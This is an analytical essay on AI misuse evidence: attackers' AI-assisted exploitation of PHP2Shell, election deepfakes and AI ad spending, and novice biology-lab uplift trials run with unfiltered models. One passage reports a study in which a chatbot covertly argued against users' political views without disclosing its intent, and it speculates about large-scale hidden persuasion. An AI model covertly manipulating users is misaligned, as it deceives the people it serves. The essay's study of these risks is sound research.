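On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run commands on someone else's server. AI had helped to find the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Several companies recorded the attacks that followed almost hour by hour, which makes the case useful for measuring how quickly attackers take up a newly published flaw, though not a newly released model.

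Attackers began trying to use the flaws before the repair was released. Amazon saw attempts dating back to 17 October (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) counts 17 internet addresses used in these attempts before the flaws were officially published, and 1,187 by the evening of 25 October. Some attempts came from botnets, networks of hijacked devices whose operators only had to add one more attack to a system that was already running.

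Attempting a break-in was much easier than succeeding. By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 break-ins on decoy servers set up to attract attackers, but he had deliberately configured them to make the attack easy. That afternoon, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a real victim. The security company Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn its claim that a European government agency was a victim, because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

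Attackers had real victims by then. On 28 October, the Israeli security company Dream described a campaign, probably Chinese, against firewalls, the devices that protect a network from outside traffic. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and dates most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026), also relying on Dream, reports 25 servers and dates the activity to 25 October. On either account, the attackers needed only two to four days after the repair, and the public learned of the attacks several days later.

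The attackers began with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them down by country and software version to 240. They broke into about a tenth of those. Dream found Claude Code installed on the attackers' systems, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested AI had helped write them. This is good evidence that the attackers used AI, but it doesn't show how much longer they would have needed without it.

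On 26 October, it would have been wrong to say that nobody had suffered a break-in, but probably right to say that there was no mass exploitation. Security companies were watching the traffic from thousands of places, so they would very likely have noticed a campaign against every vulnerable server, but they could easily miss one against 240 chosen firewalls.

Whether attackers had a working program for their targets explains most of the difference between the two. CrowdSec attributed the lack of mass exploitation to the lack of a public attack program that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. The group that Dream found had built its own program for one type of firewall. The security company Trail of Bits reportedly had one that worked on standard servers, but kept it private. The quiet therefore depended partly on nobody else building and publishing one.

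Attackers had moved much faster in July, after a flaw was repaired in WordPress, the software behind many websites. According to the security company ELLIO, they worked out the flaw from the repair within hours, and mass exploitation, meaning a very large number of attacks, began in under 48 hours. But Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) warns that successful break-ins had not necessarily risen, because the flaw affected few major versions and WordPress had forced automatic updates.

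It can even be unclear when to start counting. After a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, became public in April 2026, rfxn (2026) found a trace in one server's records that seemed to show an attacker using it in December 2025. If the date in the records is right, the attacker was using the flaw about four months before it was announced, and anyone who counted quiet days from the announcement started too late.

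GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded the first successful attacks on the company's decoys on 28 October, a week after the PHP repair. In 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruders had only left a way to get back in, so any damage there would come later. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) put the number of servers still unrepaired after two weeks at nearly 30 million. On 23 November, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another PHP flaw that reopened the same route.

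By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had reflected a real emergency or mass hysteria. Few people would ask that if attackers had taken over millions of servers. But the alarm also made organisations around the world hurry to repair their servers, which left attackers fewer targets. The six quiet weeks therefore can't show how many break-ins there would have been without the alarm.

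## Election deepfakes in 2024 and 2026

Nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in an election in 2023 or 2024, and many people expected AI to cause trouble, especially through deepfakes, which are false images, recordings or videos made with AI. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. According to PolitiFact, 16 American states passed laws about AI in elections and campaigns. Several groups of researchers later reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI had mattered much less than the warnings suggested.

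How much AI content there was, how much of it deceived anyone, and whether it changed votes are separate questions, though people who discuss this quiet period often conflate them. For example, a party can openly broadcast a large number of AI-made cartoons that fool nobody, and a voter can believe a fake video and still vote the way she always has.

### What researchers counted in 2024

The magazine WIRED kept a database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians, which leaves 35 deceptive cases out of 74 political ones.

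Much of the harmless half was ordinary campaigning. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaign material in 22 cases, and in 19 of them the aim was apparently to improve the material, not to mislead anyone. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to present news that might have got them into trouble with the government.

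Kapoor and Narayanan classified cases by intent, not by how many voters ended up believing something false. They put chatbots' wrong answers about elections in the non-deceptive half because nobody had intended them, although a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date still misleads her.

For each deceptive case, they also estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. The best-known case was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million, and it enforces its robocall rules whether or not the caller uses AI.

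Many people deceived voters without AI by using cheap fakes, which are false media made by ordinary editing, staging or mislabelling. One video used actors to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, and another slowed her speech so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition candidate Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, documented false claims about the US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

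The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only cases that had gone viral and found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Vice reported that the institute had found almost no evidence of AI affecting the European elections it analysed.

### What a list of known cases leaves out

NPR (2024) interviewed a trader in Jaipur whose friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes during the Indian election. Millions of people could share such memes without a journalist recording any of them in a database. A list of 78 cases worldwide is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be far higher.

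Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, but they found it reassuring that other lists were of similar length. The German Marshall Fund's list, for example, had 133 entries, although it had started collecting in September 2023. Two lists can both be short because both miss most cases, so it would be more useful to know how many cases they share. The capture-recapture method uses this overlap to estimate the total. If 60 of the database's 78 cases were also on the German Marshall Fund's list, the estimated total would be 78 × 133 / 60, or about 173. If only 20 were on both, it would be about 519. Even these estimates would probably be too low, since both lists would tend to include the cases that newspapers had covered.

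The seven-to-one ratio of cheap fakes to deepfakes has a similar weakness. Suppose fact-checkers recognise 80 percent of cheap fakes, because they can often find the original footage, but only 20 percent of deepfakes. The true ratio would then be less than two to one. The error could also go the other way, because deepfakes were a fashionable subject in 2024 and reporters may have looked harder for them than for old photographs with false captions. WIRED's database included a video with a hired actor that somebody had mistaken for AI.

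A database also counts a meme that 40 people saw the same as the Biden robocall. The Turing Institute reduced this problem by counting only viral cases, but watching a video doesn't necessarily change someone's vote. The 2024 counts are decent evidence that deepfakes weren't everywhere, but hardly any evidence about whether they changed votes. To judge that effect, researchers have relied mostly on what they already knew about persuasion.

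### Why cheaper fakes might not matter much

At $300 each, one video made without AI costs little, but 10,000 would cost $3 million. With AI, they might cost next to nothing. OpenAI worried about this kind of scale when it withheld GPT-2. People could have made each known deepfake by hand, but that doesn't by itself show that AI makes no difference.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the cost of making false content was never the main constraint. People who make it still have to reach an audience, and AI does not make that cheaper. The audience also has limited time. Suppose partisans view false posts 20 million times a day. If the supply rises from one million posts to ten million, the average views per post fall from 20 to two, and people see no more false content.

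Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with its message. People who despise a politician don't need a flawless video to believe the worst, and may share a claim they know is false, while the politician's supporters are unlikely to believe even a very good fake. If so, a better fake would change few minds, which explains why crude editing and mislabelled footage work as well as they do.

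Simon and Altay reach a similar conclusion from research on campaigning. They cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that contact and advertising in American general elections had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own and again found an average effect of zero. In another experiment, an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had small effects on turnout. Other researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

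If professional campaigns move so few votes with real budgets, it would be surprising if AI moved many more just by making ads cheaper. However, most of these experiments measured the effect of adding some advertising while everyone else carried on as usual, so they do not show that a candidate could safely stop advertising.

The argument has limits, most of which its proponents admit. Kapoor and Narayanan think it applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally good at reaching voters. They exclude scams, where a more convincing video could well deceive more people. Simon and Altay write about democracies and don't extend their claims to authoritarian governments. AI can also help with distribution, as it did when the Iranian operation described earlier placed columns by invented journalists in real newspapers. In a primary or a school board race, where voters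 can rely less on party loyalty, a fake might have more effect than the general-election experiments suggest.

Still, the explanation leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think better technology will eventually make AI disinformation more effective. They note that people raised similar alarms after the releases of GPT-2 and LLaMA, and even about retouched photographs. A 1912 bill in the United States would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. I would put little weight on the comparison with photographs, since a retouched photograph can't reply to its viewer as a chatbot can.

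### From $50,000 to $187 million

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test of the prediction. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. It published its first count for 2026 in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the figure kept rising.

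| Period | AI-made ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | – | Under $50,000 |
| 2026 cycle, to late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Whole 2026 cycle | – | $187 million |

The October figures come from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and the final figure comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Most of the money was spent on showing the ads, with an average of more than $600,000 per ad by October. Making them may have cost very little.

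For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found AI ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having its own staff look for AI visuals. The researchers are sure they missed some, because nobody can always tell whether an ad-maker used AI and no federal rule requires a disclaimer.

A more thorough search could explain some of the increase since 2024, but not much of it. The group described its AI count in May 2026 as a new line of analysis, so it may have missed some spending in 2024. Even if the researchers had missed 99 percent of that year's spending, the true total would have been under $5 million, and the 2026 count would still be at least 37 times as large.

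Identified AI-made ads accounted for less than 3 percent of all ad spending for the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Their share had been about 1 percent in May, so much of the later growth in spending on AI ads reflected the usual increase in advertising before an election.

Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the slow start to caution. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, that the video tools had been around for a couple of years, but campaigns worried about the ethics and about how their own supporters would react. The tools also became better and easier to use. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 83 percent of political professionals used AI at work at least weekly in 2026, up from 59 percent a year earlier.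 Adoption lag and better tools probably both contributed to the jump in spending, but their effects can't be separated using these figures. Spending grew by a factor of more than 3,000 within two years, so the tiny 2024 total was not a reliable sign that campaigns had little use for AI.

### Open campaigning and deception

Most of that money may not have paid for misuse. The Wesleyan count includes any ad made even partly with AI, and as Rogelberg notes, a campaign may have used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) gives the example of cartoonish ads for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate, which are not a misuse of AI because they are obviously cartoons.

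The ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, are harder to excuse. The campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-made Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. A group called Citizens for Sanity released six AI-made ads mocking Talarico within several days. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike, dishevelled Talarico stands in the street wearing a sign that reads "God is nonbinary".

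Satire is a reasonable defence of the crayon scene, because few viewers would think a Senate candidate had let someone film him scribbling in a Bible. The defence is weaker for the monologue, because politicians do give speeches about God and gender, and a viewer who knows little about Talarico can't easily tell which words are his.

Other ads mix real and invented material. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a realistic video based on social media posts its target had written years earlier, with the words "AI-generated" in small type in a corner. Three male candidates who lost a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, had released AI-made clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. According to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, people disagreed about whether this was dangerous deception or light-hearted fun.

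Disclaimers are a poor measure of deception. Only 27 percent of the 220 ads that Wesleyan had found by October carried one, but an unlabelled AI-generated handshake misleads nobody about anything important, and small type in a corner may do little to correct a fabricated speech. Many voters don't think a label is enough either. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) cites a poll of 1,568 likely voters in which about nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something, with or without a disclosure. But the public disapproves of much more than misuse. In the same poll, 84 percent also objected to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice, which is roughly what the Californian with laryngitis did.

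Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the $187 million paid for deliberate deception. But even 1 percent would be $1.87 million, or 37 times the total Wesleyan found in 2024. So deceptive use in paid advertising almost certainly grew a lot, even if most of the new AI ads were harmless.

### Whether the ads changed votes

The election results suggest that the ads had no large effect. Republican candidates and groups were responsible for about 90 percent of the AI-made ads, and Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot. Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race.

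The results are evidence that AI ads were not decisive, since the party that had nearly all of them should otherwise have done better. They are only weak evidence against a small effect, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections and nobody knows by how much Talarico would have won without the ads. A shift of one percentage point would be too small to see in an ordinary opinion poll but could decide a close race.

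The problem is easy to see when the side using AI won. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party released a video in which an AI-made Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Soon afterwards, as NPR reported, Suharto's son-in-law Prabowo Subianto won the presidency with Golkar's support. Prabowo's campaign had also used AI-made cartoons to soften his image. Few people would conclude from his victory alone that AI got him elected, and Talarico's victory alone is no better evidence that AI ads don't work.

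An experiment could settle the matter, but it would have to be large. Researchers would show AI ads to one random group of voters and not to another, then compare how the groups vote. They would need about 39,000 voters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. Until somebody does this, the best reason to think the effect was small is the older research on political advertising, with the 2026 results as mild support.

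AI-made attack ads should also be compared with the ordinary attack ads that campaigns would otherwise have paid for. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study that found deepfakes about as persuasive as real footage and at least as credible. Real footage rarely moves many votes in a general election, but deepfakes can show things that never happened. If voters treated a fabricated bribe like a genuine one, the fake could do as much damage as a genuine scandal. The Talarico ads did not test this, because they looked like attack ads and he had time to answer them. He ran one ad in which he walked among television sets showing the attacks, and another with the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI."

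His reply points to a different reason the ads may have failed. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads can backfire, and Shuham found Democrats deliberately avoiding and campaigning against them. The 2026 results are compatible with both explanations. If voters were punishing the use of AI, the ads might work better once people get used to it, but not if political ads hardly ever change minds.

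Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had a lot left to try. Inexperience may explain why AI ads have had no visible effect so far, but that explanation will be hard to defend if they still have none after the 2028 and 2030 elections.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued both that false content is hard to distribute and that few people are open to persuasion by it. The 2026 midterms help separate these two explanations because campaigns bought distribution, paying to run AI-made ads on television and online. If the ads still changed few votes, resistance to persuasion was probably the more important obstacle, at least in general elections.

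Some harms would not show up in the results. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worries less about people believing fakes than about dishonest people dismissing real footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Ridout fears that voters will stop trying to work out what is true. A politician who dismisses a real recording doesn't need to make a deepfake, so he wouldn't appear in WIRED's database or Wesleyan's spending figures. A lack of successful deepfakes is therefore almost no evidence about whether this harm is occurring.

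### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike ads and fake videos, which deliver the same message to everyone, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters. They also found it nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in a survey.

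Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

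An effect of 21 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that people barely change their minds about politics. Simon and Altay's evidence comes mostly from ads and brief contact with campaigns, and it may be a poor guide to the effect of a long argument with a well-informed opponent. Better tools may therefore matter after all, though more for conversation than for fake videos.

Campaigns would still have to get voters to talk to the chatbot. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation and the full effect lasted until election day, average opinion on the policy would move by about a fifth of a point. Moving it by one point would take about one voter in 20. The voters who chose to take part would probably already like the candidate, so demand would limit persuasion here too. Those who changed their minds about one economic policy might also still vote the same way.

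Covert persuasion doesn't require volunteers, because people already use chatbots for other reasons. A one-point effect is small, but a popular chatbot could have it on many millions of people at once. It would also be much harder to detect than a television ad, because fact-checkers don't see private conversations and the company best placed to notice might be the one responsible. If nobody reports a case in the next election, that will be much weaker evidence than the lack of viral deepfakes was in 2024.

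### Two forecasts from one quiet year

At the end of 2024, the quiet could have led people to forecast that AI would remain rare in campaigns, or that it would not swing elections even if it became common. The first forecast proved wrong at the next American national election, in 2026. The second has held up so far for ads and fake videos, but only the 2026 results and older experiments support it, and neither can rule out an effect of about a percentage point.

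The forecast about the volume of deepfakes extrapolated from a low count in 2024, but the number could rise as soon as campaigns got better tools or became more willing to use deepfakes. The forecast about their effect also relied on decades of research into why political messages rarely change votes, and those reasons did not depend on how many deepfakes there were in 2024. A quiet period is a better guide to the future when there is independent evidence of what caused it and that cause is likely to last.

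## Biology trials and the threshold problem

Researchers can count hundreds of AI-made advertisements in an American campaign season, but biological attacks are so rare that they have almost no cases to study. An attacker must also get many steps right in a row. AI can therefore make every step easier for years without an attack happening, and then one more modest improvement can make an attack likely.

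### Ten steps in a row

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, the attacker succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing all ten steps is p^10. If people make 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks is 20 × p^10 a year.

| Chance of success at each step | Expected successes a year | Chance of a quiet year | Chance of a quiet decade |
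|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 98% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 89% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 12% | Almost zero |

The chance of completing the whole chain rises smoothly with p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the whole chain 1.4^10, or about 29, times as likely. Completed attacks would go from one in 50 years to more than one every two years, and a further rise to 0.8 would bring about two a year. This would look like a threshold to someone who saw only the completed attacks.

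A quiet period while attackers succeed at 50 percent of the steps in an attack tells us almost nothing about the danger once they succeed at 80 percent. Suppose attackers currently succeed at either 30 or 50 percent of steps, and we consider the two equally likely. We would expect almost no successful attacks either way, so ten quiet years lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 45 percent. If a new model then adds 30 percentage points to every step, attackers who started at 30 percent reach 60 percent and complete an attack about once in eight years, while those who started at 50 percent reach 80 percent and complete about two a year.

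In practice, the steps are not equally hard, which can make a quiet period even more misleading. Suppose AI has already raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 on nine of the ten steps, but the chance on the last is stuck at 0.05. The expected rate is still only about one attack every seven years. If a later model raises the chance on the last step to 0.8, the expected rate immediately rises sixteenfold.

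Failed attempts would give an earlier warning. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the number of attempts that get through the first five steps rises from 0.6 to 3.4 a year. If police knew how far each failed attempt had got, they could notice the change before many attacks succeeded. But failures often stay hidden, as Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax release did for about two years.

### Skill, retries and the number of attempts

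The model assumes that the steps are independent, that nobody gets a second try and that the number of attempts is fixed. Righetti (2025) points out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that assuming independence makes success look too unlikely. A surgeon who has done ten operations without a mistake is probably skilled, and so is more likely than average to do the eleventh well. Suppose half of the attackers succeed at 70 percent of steps and the other half at 30 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but 20 attempts a year now lead to an average of 0.28 successes a year instead of 0.02, nearly all by the skilled half.

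Retries matter even more. If attackers can try each step twice, a 50 percent chance of success per step becomes 75 percent, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.02 to 1.1 a year. With three tries per step, it rises to more than five.

Few attackers may have that much patience. Righetti looked at past terrorist plots, surveyed experts and forecasters, and checked the results against ordinary efforts such as diets and gym memberships. He estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8 percent after a year. An AI that made each try quicker would therefore let people make more tries before giving up, even if no single try became more likely to succeed.

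Twenty attempts a year is probably far too high. Righetti considers individuals and groups of up to five people who want to start an epidemic. His central estimates imply that about three people a year worldwide would spend at least a month on it, and that someone would release a working virus about once a century. He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such individuals or groups at 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

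On this view, attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone attempts them. A more helpful AI changes little if people have no wish to start an epidemic, but if some hold back because they expect to fail, it could increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. In the ten-step model, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 makes successes about six times as common, or about twelve times if the number of attempts also doubles. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the lack of such attacks is technical difficulty, which is also partly why people rarely attempt them.

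He also considers future AI that lets an additional 10 percent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, he estimates, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to 1 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Even then, there would be about a 90 percent chance of no epidemic in ten years. A government that waited for an attack before acting would probably see nothing for a decade, and the evidence that led it to act could be an epidemic.

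### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The alternative is to measure the steps that lead to harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), written when little such research existed, concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biology. It called for analysis of the whole chain from first idea to harm. Some trials, such as the one in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), measure only written or computer-based work. Laboratory trials are slower and more expensive, but they test whether people can do the work with their hands.

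The largest public trial in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

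The participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Assessors judged whether each sample met a fixed standard without knowing which group it came from.

The trial's main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. The success rates for single tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial.

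| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant, with 80 percent succeeding with AI and 63 percent without it. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

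After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. So AI may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The same analysis gives an 85 percent chance that AI helped at least a little. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. These figures are from the original February 2026 report, before a reanalysis later that year.

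The trial doesn't justify using 1.42 in the chain model, where it would make success at ten steps 33 times as likely. The ends of the interval would give a twentyfold decrease and a 15,000-fold increase. The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical single task, whereas multiplying the effect across the tasks would have made it much higher.

People with AI did get further. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These 22 comparisons are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because the same people appear in all of them and anyone who reaches a task's sixth step has already passed the first five. A few especially diligent participants in the AI group could have put it ahead at many steps. When the researchers analyzed how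 far people got, they more cautiously estimated an 81 to 96 percent chance, depending on the task, that AI helped.

That pattern is roughly what one would expect when AI helps mainly with the early steps in a chain. Help with choosing a method or getting started lets more people reach the hard part, but the number who finish barely changes until they also get help with that part. When people asked for help assembling DNA, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right ones about as often as the other group.

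The participants may also have used AI poorly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model find the problem. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have improved their results. The AI group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

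The results also give a rough test of the independence assumption. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about four people in the whole trial should have managed both, but nine did. The numbers are small, but they fit Righetti's point that people who get through one hard step are more likely to get through the next. Attendance may explain part of this, since people who dropped out early failed at everything that came later.

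### What the trial could have detected

The participants' failure to do better with AI resembles a quiet period. The trial's equivalent of the detection probability d is its statistical power, the probability of a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers can calculate power, but they mostly have to guess d for real misuse.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent would with it. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. At the completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12 percent with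 AI. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant a rate of about 17 percent.

A non-significant result was therefore 64 percent likely if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent likely if AI made no difference. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should have lowered the probability of a doubling from 50 to about 40 percent. The actual counts are somewhat more informative, because the AI group did slightly worse. Given that nine people finished, the chance that exactly four were in the AI group is 25 percent if AI made no difference, 11 percent if it doubled the odds and 4 percent if it tripled them. Someone who began with even odds between a doubling and no effect should therefore put a doubling at about 30 percent. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 14 percent.

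The trial is far stronger evidence against the large effects that many people had expected. If a quarter of novices could normally finish with these models, the chance of four or fewer out of 77 finishing would be about one in 200,000. The trial did not show that AI is useless to novices, but it was large enough to be informative.

Detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate with 80 percent power would take more than 300 people in each group. That may be affordable. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, put its cost at $1.9 million in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and said most of the costs were fixed. He considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

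A trial of a single step needs fewer people. With about 70 in each group, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 70 percent, and it can finish in eight weeks. In the ten-step model with 20 attempts a year, it would take about five and a half years without a successful attack to shift the odds by a factor of 20 toward the 50 percent rate. If the true rate were 70 percent, about three attacks would probably succeed in that time.

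### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested the same idea at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used the internet alone.

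On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, the AI group would still have had at least three of the four successes about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without it. A final chemical test found the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without it.

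The staff helped participants who got stuck, so the study can't show how many would have finished alone. This help may also have hidden some of the benefit of AI, because people without AI could ask the staff instead. Retries can matter too, since two of the four people who had failed without AI got through all three days on their second attempt.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should not aim for statistical significance at all, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. They would rather record where each person goes wrong and how AI changes that. In their early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The written answers from o1 avoided this mistake but were often so long that they slowed people down. Researchers can use such observations to find the step where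 people get stuck, which matters a lot if that step alone is preventing them from succeeding. But a government can't use them to determine whether AI makes success 10 percent or ten times more likely, because that requires measuring success rates among enough people.

They also recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI. The larger trial easily met that condition, which would have made only small effects hard to detect. If nobody could finish without AI and one in ten could with it, a trial of that size would have about a 90 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Very hard tasks are therefore good for detecting when AI first makes something possible for novices, but bad for measuring gradual improvement before then.

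### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the larger trial before they knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing all core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
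|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best but made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could partly be chance. All three groups expected AI to help much more than it seems to have done.

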